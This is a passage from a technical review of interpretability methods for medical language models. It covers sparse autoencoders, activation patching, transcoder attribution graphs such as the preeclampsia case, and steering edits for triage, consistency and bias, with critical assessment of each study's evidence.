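The features O'Neill and colleagues found included infectious mononucleosis, fractures of the femur and the heart's chambers. They had a language model describe each feature, then tested whether a model could use the description to predict which texts would activate the feature. The mononucleosis description scored a perfect 1.00. But GemmaScope's features for the words "often" and "get" scored 0.98 and 0.99, so a high score shows that a description is accurate, not that the feature is medically useful. One medical feature, described as "Lapse", scored 0.97. It activated on both heart valve prolapse and uterine prolapse, which are very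 different conditions whose names both contain "lapse".

Human labels have problems too, because physicians can disagree about what a feature represents. *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Metzger, Patil and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a feature that fires on "chest pain", "ST segment" and "troponin", which one physician might label a heart attack and another unstable angina. The paper recommends recording such disagreements instead of just taking a majority vote.

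The medical SAEs still left part of each activation unexplained. Researchers call this error "dark matter" when it may contain concepts that the SAE missed. O'Neill and colleagues found that a linear formula predicted less of this error for their SAEs than for GemmaScope, which suggests that the medical SAEs missed fewer of the concepts an SAE can represent. They conclude that a reasonably sized medical SAE can learn every feature its field requires. This conclusion goes too far, because the remaining error could include a concept that matters to a particular patient, such as a rare drug interaction.

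### Features that change between training runs

An SAE starts training from random numbers, and a different start can produce different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30% of features reappeared in a second run of an SAE with about 131,000 features. The overlap is much higher in smaller SAEs. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), 91.8% of features matched across runs of an SAE with 512 features, but only 54.5% matched with 32,768. The SAEs in the concept-center study had between 16,384 and 131,072 features.

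The features that disappear between training runs may matter less. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, a small older model. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Removing stable features damaged the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features more often responded to word fragments. As a group, they covered similar regions of activation space in each run, so the SAEs seemed to divide the same information differently.

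This may explain why concept centers are more reproducible than single features. Vaidyanathan and colleagues trained a new SAE for II-Medical-8B, and its chapter directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.835 with those of the original SAE. An auditor tracking a single feature, such as one for kidney failure, has less reason to expect it to be reproducible and should check that it reappears in a second training run.

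A reproducible feature can still be uninformative. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) froze parts of SAEs at random values and trained the rest. These partly random SAEs scored about as well as fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 versus 0.90), detecting known concepts (0.69 versus 0.72) and editing the model's behavior (0.73 versus 0.72). In artificial data with known concepts, three of four SAE designs found only 7 to 9% of the concepts while explaining 71% of the variation. The fourth found 43%. All four mostly found the most common concepts, which is a concern in medicine because rare diseases are easy to miss. The concept-center study did not include a partly random SAE for comparison, so it is unclear how much the trained features contributed.

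### Is a plain direction good enough?

Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that their SAE directions steered better than plain differences of means. The best increase in Qwen3-8B was 0.038 with the SAE and 0.003 without it. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe the opposite result in a test of controlling which language a model writes in. A plain direction scored 84.5 and an SAE direction scored 42.3. In that test, the two methods used different layers, so the SAE may not have caused the whole gap.

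Because the SAE's decoder only multiplies and adds, the concept center equals the difference between the average reconstructed activations. A perfect SAE would give the same direction as a plain difference of means, so any advantage of the concept center must come from what the reconstruction leaves out. Vaidyanathan and colleagues suggest that the plain direction includes patterns that merely accompany a chapter, as old age accompanied kidney failure in the toy example. An SAE could also discard something useful, so researchers should test both directions on each task.

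### Mapping layers instead of features

Some researchers look for the layers that handle a type of knowledge, without isolating a direction for it. *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models* (Marinescu, Gruber and Fajardo, 2025; accepted at ICLR 2026) applies four methods to five models. The researchers projected activations into a simpler space to see which prompts clustered together, and measured how sensitive the output was to each layer's weights. They also skipped layers one at a time and had GPT-4o grade how much this damaged the output. Finally, they copied a layer's output from one prompt into another and checked whether the answer followed.

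| Type of knowledge | Layers identified in Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|
| Age | 0–5 |
| Symptoms | 0–9 and 15–40 |
| Diseases | 0–5, possibly 27–37 |
| Drugs | 15–45 |
| Drug doses | 0–40, inconclusive |

The map is least precise for doses, where it covers half the model. A developer could use it to find roughly where to start looking, but not to learn how the model chose 2.5 mg.

The projections also suggest that some medical quantities don't follow a straight line. In Llama, age had a sharp break between 17 and 18. For several diseases, the activations for late stages curved back toward those for healthy people, so a single direction for severity could give a very sick patient and a mildly ill one similar scores. But projections can distort distances, so some of these shapes may not exist in the original activations. In Gemma3-27B and MedGemma-27B, for example, the projected activations collapsed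 together in the middle layers, although Vaidyanathan and colleagues could still identify ICD chapters across many of the same models' layers.

### When the format changes the stage

Modi, Krull and Johnson (2026) used SAEs to investigate cancer staging, a clinical task on which models perform inconsistently. They made 355 systematic changes to cancer cases that physicians had checked, and gave the altered cases to GPT-5, MedGemma-27B and OpenBioLLM-70B. Changing only the format of the prompt shifted staging accuracy by over 50%. The models also sometimes gave a definite stage when the case didn't contain enough information to determine one.

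Modi and colleagues trained SAEs on text from 50,000 MIMIC-IV notes to compare two open models, MedGemma and OpenBioLLM. In MedGemma, strong features mostly represented which word was present, and weak features represented its meaning in context. OpenBioLLM spread this information more evenly. An auditor who looked only at MedGemma's strongest features might therefore see "metastasis" and miss that the scan had ruled it out. The researchers report that these differences changed how the models responded to retrieved information, so a retrieval method that helps one model could harm the other. They could not use SAEs to explain GPT-5's behavior because its weights are not public.

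### Choosing an instrument

Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a well-tuned probe when the concept is known, and with a plain direction when the goal is to control the output. A developer who wants to know whether a model encodes a creatinine of 1.9 mg/dL can train a probe on labeled cases in which only the creatinine varies. Metzger and colleagues estimate that the computing for one SAE costs $1,000 to $4,000, and each layer needs its own. They caution that SAE features can help auditors form hypotheses about errors but can't establish that a recommendation is safe.

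An SAE is more useful than a probe when researchers don't know what to look for. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, found features in Gemma-2 models that fired on both "African American" and "incarceration". A probe trained to detect a patient's race might have worked well without revealing that association. When Ahsan and Wallace strengthened such a feature, the models wrote about Black patients and sometimes added stigmatizing details, so the association could affect what a clinician reads.

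## Tracing a diagnosis through the model's computation

A probe or a sparse autoencoder can show that a model represents pregnancy or high blood pressure, but not how the model gets from there to a diagnosis. To find the steps in between, researchers measure how one part of the model affects another.

### Copying activations between prompts

Marinescu and colleagues made part of their map of medical knowledge by activation patching, copying an activation from one prompt's run into another's to see whether the answer changes. Suppose an 84-year-old man weighs 75 kg and has a creatinine of 1.9 mg/dL. He meets two of the apixaban label's three criteria for a lower dose, so his dose is 2.5 mg. With a creatinine of 1.0, he would meet only one, and his dose would be 5 mg. The researcher runs both versions, then reruns the first once per layer, each time replacing the last token's activation at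 that layer with the one from the second version. If the swap changes the answer to 5 mg at layer 20 but not at layer 10, the effect of his creatinine reached the last token between those layers.

Wang (2025), in *Unveiling Biomedical Question Answering Pathways in Large Language Models*, a thesis from Brown University, applied patching to parts smaller than a whole layer: the multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) and individual attention heads of Llama-3.2-1B. The first prompt contained a yes-or-no research question with the abstract that answers it, and the second left out the abstract. Testing each connection separately would take one run per connection, so Wang estimated all the effects at once:

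change in score ≈ (value without the abstract − value with it) × sensitivity of the score to that value

The score measures how strongly the model prefers the correct answer to the wrong one. Wang used 100 short questions to select the 100 most important connections, once before and once after fine-tuning the model on similar questions. Only 17 connections appeared in both sets.

The thesis interprets the change as more efficient computation, but that is hard to establish from these results. The fine-tuned model answered 67% of test questions correctly with the abstract and 64% without it, and it tended to answer yes when uncertain. Its new connections may partly reflect this bias toward yes. They also link components with names like "mlp.7", which have no medical meaning.

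### Replacing a layer with readable features

A transcoder makes the parts of the model's computation easier to interpret. It has an encoder and a decoder like those of a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input, as *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) describes. Its features therefore capture what the layer does, whereas a sparse autoencoder is trained to reconstruct the activation it receives.

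*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's version, the cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads from one layer but can contribute to the outputs of all later MLPs, which merges long chains of near-identical features. The largest set for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from October 2024, has 30 million features. On average, 235 are active per token, and the reconstruction error is 21.7%.

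### Making one graph

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) used these features to trace a diagnosis in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The prompt describes a 32-year-old woman who is 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, a blood pressure of 162/98 and mildly raised liver enzymes. It ends mid-sentence, just before naming one other symptom to ask about. The model's most likely answer was "visual disturbances", followed by "proteinuria" (protein in the urine). Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition involving high blood pressure.

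The researchers first ran the prompt and recorded the model's activations. They then built a replacement for the model that works only on this prompt. Transcoder features replace the MLPs, and error terms add back whatever the features miss. The replacement also reuses the recorded attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others. It therefore produces exactly the same output as the original model, although it may compute that output differently.

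Next, software calculated how much each feature affected the others. With attention fixed, this is simple multiplication:

influence of feature s on feature t = activation of s × weight from s to t

In an attribution graph, each feature is a node and each influence is an arrow. The numbers below are invented, but their order matches the paper, in which pregnancy contributed most to the preeclampsia features and blood pressure came second.

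| Source | Activation | Weight | Influence on "preeclampsia" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| High blood pressure | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Liver abnormalities | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Error term | – | – | 0.4 |

Pregnancy supplies half of the preeclampsia features' total input of 4.0. To measure pregnancy's total influence on the final answer, the software multiplies the shares along each path and adds up the results. For example, if preeclampsia supplies 60% of the input to the visual-symptom features, which supply 40% of the input to the word "visual", the path's strength is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.12.

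Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the software prunes the nodes and arrows that have little influence on the answer. Ameisen and colleagues typically removed about 90% of the nodes while losing about 20% of the explained behavior. A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes.

The researchers then grouped related features by hand. The preeclampsia group included features that respond to the word "preeclampsia", to the condition's symptoms, or to any discussion of the condition. These features were active even though the word doesn't appear in the prompt. Features for disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts, another possible cause of the pain, were active at the same time. The preeclampsia group promoted features for visual problems and protein in the urine.

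Finally, the researchers tested the graph on the original model by suppressing the preeclampsia features. This weakened the features for the condition's other signs and changed the model's most likely answer to decreased appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder disease.

### How much the preeclampsia case proves

The changed answer is good evidence that the preeclampsia features influenced the original one. The paper doesn't describe suppressing unrelated features for comparison, but a random disturbance would be unlikely to produce a symptom of the rival diagnosis. The weakening of the other features is less convincing because the intervention method can guarantee some of these effects, so the researchers give the most weight to changes in the model's output. They usually suppress a feature by setting it to a negative multiple of its original value, which is a stronger intervention than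 setting it to zero and may put the model in a state it wouldn't normally reach.

After naming the symptom, the model wrote that the case strongly suggested preeclampsia. That explanation alone doesn't show whether the model added the diagnosis afterward to justify its answer. The graph and the intervention suggest that it was already using the diagnosis when it chose the symptom.

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), a philosophy paper, argues that a model merely repeating medical text would have produced a graph with arrows running straight from the prompt's words to "visual disturbances". It concludes that this kind of graph can justify trust in this type of diagnosis for this type of case. Even this limited conclusion seems too strong to draw from one textbook patient. Lindsey and colleagues call the case a proof of concept and warn against relying on models' medical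 answers without human experts.

They also traced three other cases.

| Patient | Symptom the model asked about | Main paths in the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, 35, with a severe headache that began at the gym | Neck stiffness | Headache → bleeding around the brain → "neck"; features for meningitis symptoms were also active, although meningitis was unlikely |
| Woman, 24, with fever, confusion and a stiff neck | Rash | Stiff neck → meningitis → "rash" |
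| Man, 45, with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles | Chest pain | Breathlessness and swollen ankles → heart failure → "chest"; acute coronary syndrome → "chest" |

The man's case is the least clear. The model's representation of acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, promoted the answer but received only weak input from his symptoms. The model's written explanation, that chest pain would change the urgency of his care, was medically sound. But Lindsey and colleagues couldn't tell from the graph whether the answer depended on urgency or on how well chest pain would distinguish the two diagnoses.

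### Parallel routes in a medically trained model

Developers often fine-tune a general model on medical text, after which transcoders made for the original model stop working. In *Efficient Transcoder Adaptation for Fine-Tuned Models*, Tan, Xue and colleagues (2026) found that combining a fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B with the original transcoders almost never gave the right top token. They developed a method that takes less compute than training new transcoders. They fine-tuned only the model's MLPs on about 24,000 medical examples, leaving the attention layers unchanged. They then adapted the existing transcoders on the same data and, in a second stage, fitted them to the new MLPs' outputs.

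Adapting the transcoders took 1 million tokens and 0.2 hours on an H100 GPU, compared with about 1 billion tokens and 210 hours to train them from scratch. Adaptation saves this compute only if someone has already trained transcoders for the original model. The method's justification also depends on the attention layers being unchanged, so it may not work for a medical model whose developers updated every layer.

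The researchers used the transcoders to compare the model before and after fine-tuning. For a patient with HIV, the original model's graph had two kinds of route:

- **Pattern matching:** Fever, weight loss and thrush (a yeast infection) pointed directly to HIV.
- **Multi-hop reasoning:** Fever led to flu, then to pneumococcal infection, then to tuberculosis.

The model gave more weight to the second route, which is medically wrong because a different bacterium causes tuberculosis. After fine-tuning, a new route ran from viruses and pathogens through opportunistic infections and immune deficiency to HIV, which became the model's top diagnosis. In a diabetes case, the original model reached the right answer mainly by pattern matching.

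Tan and colleagues offer thin evidence for describing the change in the HIV case as a move toward genuine causal understanding. They labeled correct and incorrect reasoning features by hand in only 10 samples, and they report no interventions to test the routes. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on a diagnosis benchmark only from 50.8% to 52.3%. The same arithmetic also produces the arrows from "immune deficiency" to "HIV" and from "thrush" to "HIV", so calling one of them reasoning is the researchers' interpretation.

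The finding of parallel routes is more believable because Lindsey and colleagues also saw them in Claude. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model used features for Texas as an intermediate step, but a direct route from Dallas to Austin also contributed. If medical answers work this way, a correct chain in a graph may be only part of the reason for an answer. A longer route isn't necessarily better, since in the original model's HIV graph the direct associations were right and the chain was wrong.

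The number of steps in a graph also depends on the tool used to build it. For one non-medical prompt, Ameisen and colleagues found an average path length of 2.3 with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders, the type that Tan and colleagues used. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows in a toy model that a cross-layer transcoder can replace a process with several steps by a sum of single steps. The output stays the same, but the graph doesn't show how the model produced it. An auditor who sees direct associations in such a graph therefore can't conclude that the model skipped the intermediate reasoning.

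### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from those successes. Even in the published examples, the graphs show only a small part of what the model computed.

One reason is error terms, which feed into other nodes but which nobody can interpret or trace to a source. The replacement score measures the share of influence that travels from the prompt to the answer without passing through an error term. One of Ameisen and colleagues' example graphs, from a smaller model, scored 0.61, so 39% of the influence passed through at least one error term. A joint review by several research groups, introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, reports that error terms often prevent researchers from tracing important steps. The problem was severe when a prompt contained scrambled words,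 because almost every node on those words was an error term. Hospital notes full of abbreviations and typing errors could cause similar trouble.

The graphs also don't explain attention. They show what information moved between tokens, but not why. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that marks the correct option, but didn't show how the model identified that option. This is a serious limitation in medicine, where many benchmarks use multiple-choice questions. In July 2025 Anthropic published a way to add explanations of attention to the graphs, according to RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a feed of the company's research posts. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead retrains GPT-2 so that its attention uses fewer connections. About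 one-sixteenth as many links between tokens then accounted for 90% of the influence, which makes the retrained model, though not the original, easier to trace.

Graphs also normally show only active features. If the model had suppressed a diagnosis that a doctor would want to consider, the graph wouldn't show it unless the researchers already knew to look for it.

### Hours of work and short prompts

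A trained researcher usually needs one to two hours to understand a graph, and longer to test it. Much of that time goes into naming and grouping features, and the names can be wrong. Researchers can't check a "preeclampsia" feature against every possible input, and Ameisen and colleagues made numerous labeling mistakes even with simple addition, where they could check every feature against every possible problem.

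Language models can now do some of this work. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) gave a model the feature descriptions and had it group the features. On questions about capitals, it recovered the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts, and its groups were as interpretable as those made by people. The researchers also annotated 1,000 graphs automatically and had a model pick out the ones worth examining by hand. This could make it practical to compare many patients, although these tests weren't medical. Anthropic's feed also lists a May 2026 method that trains Claude to translate its internal state into ordinary language. The translation would be quicker to read than a graph, but it could be plausible but wrong, so researchers would still need to test it by intervention.

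*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) extends the tools to larger models, including transcoders for a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters. The paper argues that many transcoder features are really just the model's own neurons, and its neuron-based replacements matched the original models' outputs better than transcoders did. If that holds up, researchers could avoid much of the computation needed to train transcoders. *Cross-Layer TopK* (November 2026) improves the replacement score by 0.04 over a similar design with the same number of active features. It tested 100 prompts, which it calls a substantial evaluation because each graph takes so much computation. A regulator would need far more prompts to estimate how often a model reasons safely.

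There has been less progress on longer texts. The preeclampsia prompt has 44 words, and Wang used only questions under 400 tokens to save memory. *CodeCircuit* (2026), which traces how a small model writes computer code, skipped prompts longer than 550 characters. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), one graph for a simple question about an image took 20 minutes on an H100. A patient's record can run to hundreds of pages, and the deciding fact may be a single lab value that the model has to find through attention, which standard graphs don't explain. Each graph also covers only one token of the answer, so for the apixaban question an auditor would need at least one graph for the drug and another for the dose.

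## Correcting medical errors from inside the model

When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the preeclampsia features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model's question changed to one about a different symptom, so an internal edit can change a medical answer. Repairing a model is harder because the edit has to correct wrong answers without changing right ones, including for patients the developer has never seen.

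### Making an edit and scoring it

Steering an activation h along a direction v gives:

new activation = h + α × v

The strength α sets how hard the edit pushes. Suppressing an SAE feature instead subtracts its contribution, where f is the feature's current strength and d is its direction:

new activation = h − f × d

Developers can also clamp a feature, which means holding it at a chosen value, such as its average in cases the model got right.

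Any edit is likely to correct some errors and break some correct answers, so researchers need to count both at each strength. In a constructed example, a triage model reads 1,000 patient messages, of which 100 describe a hazard. It detects 60 hazards and misses 40. The clinic is willing to accept ten false alarms to catch one more hazard, so each false alarm costs 0.1:

net benefit = hazards corrected − hazards lost − 0.1 × new false alarms

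| Strength | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost | New false alarms | Net among hazards | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4 | 4 | 5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Medium | 12 | 3 | 20 | +9 | +7 |
| High | 20 | 2 | 120 | +18 | +6 |

The medium strength is slightly better than the high one when false alarms are included, although the high strength looks twice as good when only hazards are counted. If the clinic would accept only five false alarms per extra hazard, the high strength does net harm (−6).

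### Missed hazards that a probe can detect

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether internal edits could make a model detect hazards it had missed. They used 200 vignettes written by a physician, 132 of them with hazards, and 200 real messages from patients on Medicaid (US public insurance for people with low incomes), 12 of them with hazards. The hazards ranged from drug interactions to suicide risk. Software counted a hazard as detected if the model's free-text reply contained a phrase such as "call 911" or "same day".

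Qwen 2.5 7B, a general-purpose open model, detected 65 of the 144 hazards (45%) and correctly dismissed 84% of the benign cases. Steerling-8B, which passes its computation through 33,732 named concepts that a user can adjust, detected 51 hazards (35%) and dismissed 70% of the benign cases. Yet a probe trained on Qwen's activations ranked a hazard above a benign case 98.2% of the time. Basu and colleagues subtract Qwen's 45.1% detection rate from this figure and report a "knowledge-action gap" of 53 percentage points.

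They then tried four methods. In Steerling, they reset the 20 concepts most associated with each type of hazard. In Qwen, they clamped 20 hazard-related SAE features at layer 14. The other two methods added the difference between the average activations for detected and missed hazards, one at layer 22 and the other at layer 23.

| Edit | Strength | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost | Net |
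|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling, hazard concepts | Set to 0 | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | −8 |
| Steerling, random concepts | Set to 0 | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 | −3 |
| Qwen, SAE features | 1× and 2× average | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 |
| Qwen, difference at layer 22 | 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 | 0 |
| | 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | +11 |
| Qwen, difference at layer 23 | 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 0 |
| | 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | +15 |
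| Qwen, random direction | 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 | 0 |
| | 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 | −6 |

The Steerling rows cover only the physician's vignettes. The best edit corrected only 24% of Qwen's missed hazards. The paper concludes that only the layer-23 method had a net benefit, but its results also show a net benefit for the layer-22 method. This is unsurprising because the two methods are nearly identical. The researchers ran out of computing time before testing a random direction at strength 10.

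The +15 could also overstate the benefit of steering, because it leaves out false alarms. The direction points from missed hazards toward detected ones, so it may push the model toward urgent advice in general. Qwen had correctly dismissed 216 benign cases, and the paper doesn't report how many of these became false alarms after steering. Basu and colleagues also calculated the direction from the same cases they tried to correct, which could inflate the result.

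The failure of the SAE features is hard to interpret. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the edit. But clamping random features also changed no classifications, so the edit may not have taken effect. Basu and colleagues report no test that rules this out.

The paper's 53-point gap is probably too large, because it compares a ranking score with a detection rate, which are different quantities. The probe's accuracy was 96% and that of Qwen's replies was 70%, a gap of 26 points. The phrase-matching software also missed urgent advice in unexpected wording. A refined version raised Qwen's detection rate from 45% to 73%, which reduces the 53-point gap to 25 points.

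The probe may also have relied on shortcuts. Most hazards came from the physician's vignettes and most benign cases from real messages, so a classifier that used only the source would rank a hazard above a benign case about 83% of the time, counting ties as half. The probe scored 96% at the first layer, before the model had done most of its computation. Much of what it detected may therefore be wording, so its score is weaker evidence that Qwen had inferred the danger to the patient.

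### When the answer format causes the error

Some apparent triage errors depend on how the model has to answer. A study in *Nature Medicine* reported that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of emergencies. The study's prompts required the model to answer with one of four letters and banned it from asking clarifying questions. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this format mattered.

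On one asthma case, GPT-5.2 correctly recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it could write freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro's count rose from 0 to 25. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

The effect reversed when the researchers used the original study's 60 cases, rewritten in patients' language. Six models averaged 84.4% when forced to answer with a letter and 78.7% in free text. On the four clearest emergencies, the models under-triaged 21% of the time with a letter and 50% in free text. The AI judges scored all of those free-text misses as advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, but many of the replies told the patient to be seen the same day, and to go to the emergency department if a test was high or symptoms returned. Editing the model's internals to correct such replies might only make it blunter.

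In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) looked for the format effect inside three open models. While a model read the patient's story, a probe could identify emergencies almost perfectly in either format (AUC 0.95 to 1.00). At the last token before the model chose a letter, the probe's AUC fell to 0.87 in Gemma 3 4B, 0.84 in Gemma 3 12B and 0.53 in Qwen3-8B, where it was close to guessing.

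Editing the features and direction linked to the format changed at most 2 of Gemma 3 4B's 60 answers. Changing which letter stood for which option raised the same model's accuracy from 55.0% to an average of 69.8% across all other arrangements, close to its 71.7% in free text. This required no access to the model's internals, but it isn't a general remedy, because the larger Gemma and Qwen gained nothing from it.

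### Steering a model's reasoning

*Benchmark Integrity and Reasoning-Trace Errors in Medical Question Answering* (Liu, Liu and Wright, 2026, *Journal of Medical Internet Research*) reports the most favorable result for steering on exam questions. Liu and colleagues first checked MedQA, the standard set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. OpenAI's o1 answered 63 of the 1,273 test questions incorrectly. They traced these 63 to the original question banks and found that 14 lacked a necessary figure and 12 had ambiguities that the banks had since corrected. So 41% of the apparent errors came from flawed questions. They didn't check the questions that o1 got right, some of which may be flawed too.

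They sorted the other 37 errors by what went wrong in the written reasoning:

| Type of error | o1's errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Combining information | 11 | Focusing on asbestos exposure and neglecting weight loss and heavy smoking |
| Choosing treatment | 11 | Picking an antifungal drug that guidelines don't list first |
| Diagnosing | 9 | Starting heparin before imaging the brain's blood vessels |
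| Basic principles | 6 | Misunderstanding what a p-value assumes |

For the repair, they used a much smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They trained an SAE on layer 19, looked for features active around words typical of reasoning, and strengthened those features.

| Benchmark | No steering | Strength 2 | Strength 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 56.8% | 59.7% | 58.9% |
| PubMedQA (questions about research abstracts) | 70.8% | 73.9% | 73.7% |
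| MedMCQA (Indian entrance exams) | 50.5% | 52.2% | 52.5% |

The gains on the first two benchmarks were statistically significant, but at strength 4 the reasoning on MedQA grew from 1,682 to 2,912 tokens. Liu and colleagues argue that longer reasoning doesn't explain the gains, because longer answers were no more accurate than shorter ones within each condition. This argument is weak because models tend to write more on harder questions. Prompting the model to reason for longer without steering would be a better test. The researchers left that to future work, along with strengthening random features.

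They also ranked features on each benchmark by accuracy after steering. If those rankings determined which features they reported, some of the gain could be luck. The study doesn't show that steering fixed any particular type of error. Several features seemed to match the error types, but the errors came from o1 and the features from another model.

### Making answers consistent across phrasings

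*PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) studies a narrower fault, in which a model changes its answer when a question is reworded. For example, a model may answer no to "Is there a pneumothorax?" and yes when the question says "collapsed lung" instead. The benchmark pairs 26,850 questions about chest X-rays with 92,856 paraphrases.

In MedGemma-4B, a feature at layer 17 was strong for formal questions ("Is cardiomegaly present?") and weak for casual ones ("Big heart?"). Formal phrasing made the model more reluctant to report a finding. In 158 cases where a paraphrase had flipped the answer, undoing the paraphrase's effect on this feature restored the original answer in 23. A further experiment compared suppressing the feature on every question with a simple alternative, software that rewrote each question as "Is [finding] present in this chest radiograph?"

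| Method | Questions with a flipped answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 15.6% | 78.2% |
| Suppress a random feature | 15.4% | 78.1% |
| Suppress the phrasing feature | 10.8% | 76.9% |
| Rewrite the question | 12.4% | 77.6% |
| Suppress and rewrite | 9.2% | 76.1% |

Suppression worked better than rewriting, and the random control shows that the effect was specific to the feature. Suppression also reduced flips on Spanish X-rays, from 42.4% to 33.8%. The model's answers depended slightly more on the image afterward, so it didn't become more consistent by ignoring the X-ray.

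Still, although this edit made the model more consistent, accuracy fell by 1.3 points. By the scoring above, it broke more correct answers than it fixed wrong ones. Rewriting could also be improved. The remaining flips must come from phrasings that the software failed to standardize, because a model that always picks its most likely token gives the same answer to identical questions about the same image. The paper's main benchmark table lists a flip rate of 6.7% for the same model and hospital, apparently because it counts individual paraphrases instead of questions.

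### Race and gender

Ahsan and Wallace, whose SAE features linked Black patients with incarceration, also tested whether those features affect predictions. They asked two Gemma-2 models whether each of 500 hospital patients was at risk of becoming belligerent. Strengthening the feature for Black patients raised the share of yes answers by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Strengthening the equivalent feature for white patients changed the share by −1 and +9 points. None of the models' written explanations gave race as a reason. Ahsan and Wallace chose the strength partly to produce many yes answers, so these figures are closer to a maximum than to the feature's effect in normal use.

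Suppressing the feature worked well on a simple task. When asked to invent a patient with cocaine abuse, the smaller model described a Black patient 88% of the time. An instruction to avoid stereotypes lowered this to 64%, and suppression lowered it to 46%.

The order reversed on realistic tasks, where prompting worked better than suppressing race features. The models read hospital notes or pain cases that differed only in the patient's stated race. Suppressing race features made no difference in three of five tests and very little in the other two. A one-sentence instruction not to make assumptions based on race reduced the bias in four of the five, although it overcorrected in the cocaine test. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in longer cases a model may spread information about race across many features and mix it with clinical concepts.

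Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) had more success in *Trajectory-Guided Steering* by correcting only selected answers. Their main model, Llama-3.1-8B, used discharge summaries to predict whether each of 16 diseases was present. Changing one gender word altered its answer about hypertension in 53.5% of cases.

The method checks which answer the model favors at an early layer and at the last layer. If both layers favor the same answer and the preference grows, the method pushes the output further toward that answer. If both favor yes but the preference doesn't grow, it pushes the output toward no. Otherwise it does nothing. The method uses the model's internals to decide when to act, but it changes only the final scores of the answer words.

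The method corrected 17.7% of errors and made 1.3% of correct answers wrong, for a net gain of 201 correct answers. These rates imply about 390 corrections and 190 new errors among roughly 17,000 answers, so accuracy rose by only about 1.2 points. The effect on gender was larger, and inconsistency for hypertension fell to 38.0%.

Two prompts asking for an objective or purely clinical judgment caused net losses of 83 and 126 correct answers. Asking for step-by-step reasoning caused a net loss of 6,206, but the scoring counted any reply without a recognizable answer as wrong, so much of that loss may be a formatting problem. On a subset where the new method gained 146 correct answers, two standard steering methods gained 3 and 19.

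### Why the results differ

Whether an internal correction works seems to depend mostly on the task. One feature may capture much of a model's sensitivity to formal wording, which is a narrow behavior, but missing a drug interaction can have many causes. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied MedQA questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually answered correctly but sometimes got wrong after long reasoning. A probe could detect these failures somewhat better than chance, yet 29 steering setups produced almost no change in accuracy. About 88% of the failure direction overlapped with a general direction separating correct from incorrect answers. Erasing the failure signal lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while erasing random directions did no harm. The failure signal apparently shared directions with the model's useful computation, so the edit couldn't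 remove the signal without damaging that computation.

The location of the edit also matters. Basu and colleagues' probe averaged activations over the whole message, but their edits at layers 22 and 23 changed activations only at the last token. If urgency is easy to detect in the patient's story but only weakly detectable where the answer begins, as in Qwen3-8B, a good probe doesn't identify a good place to edit. Choosing another layer may not be enough, since Liu's failed setups included edits to several layers at once.

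Model size can't explain much of the disagreement. All the edited models have between 2 and 9 billion parameters, and both successes and failures occurred at around 8 billion. None of these results shows what would happen in a frontier model.

Choosing an edit's settings on the test data can make the edit look better than it is. Sakib and colleagues first chose their settings this way, then chose them again using a separate 30% of the data and reached the same conclusions. The other favorable results need a similar check. Steering toward medical concept centers had a related problem because it required knowing the right specialty in advance.

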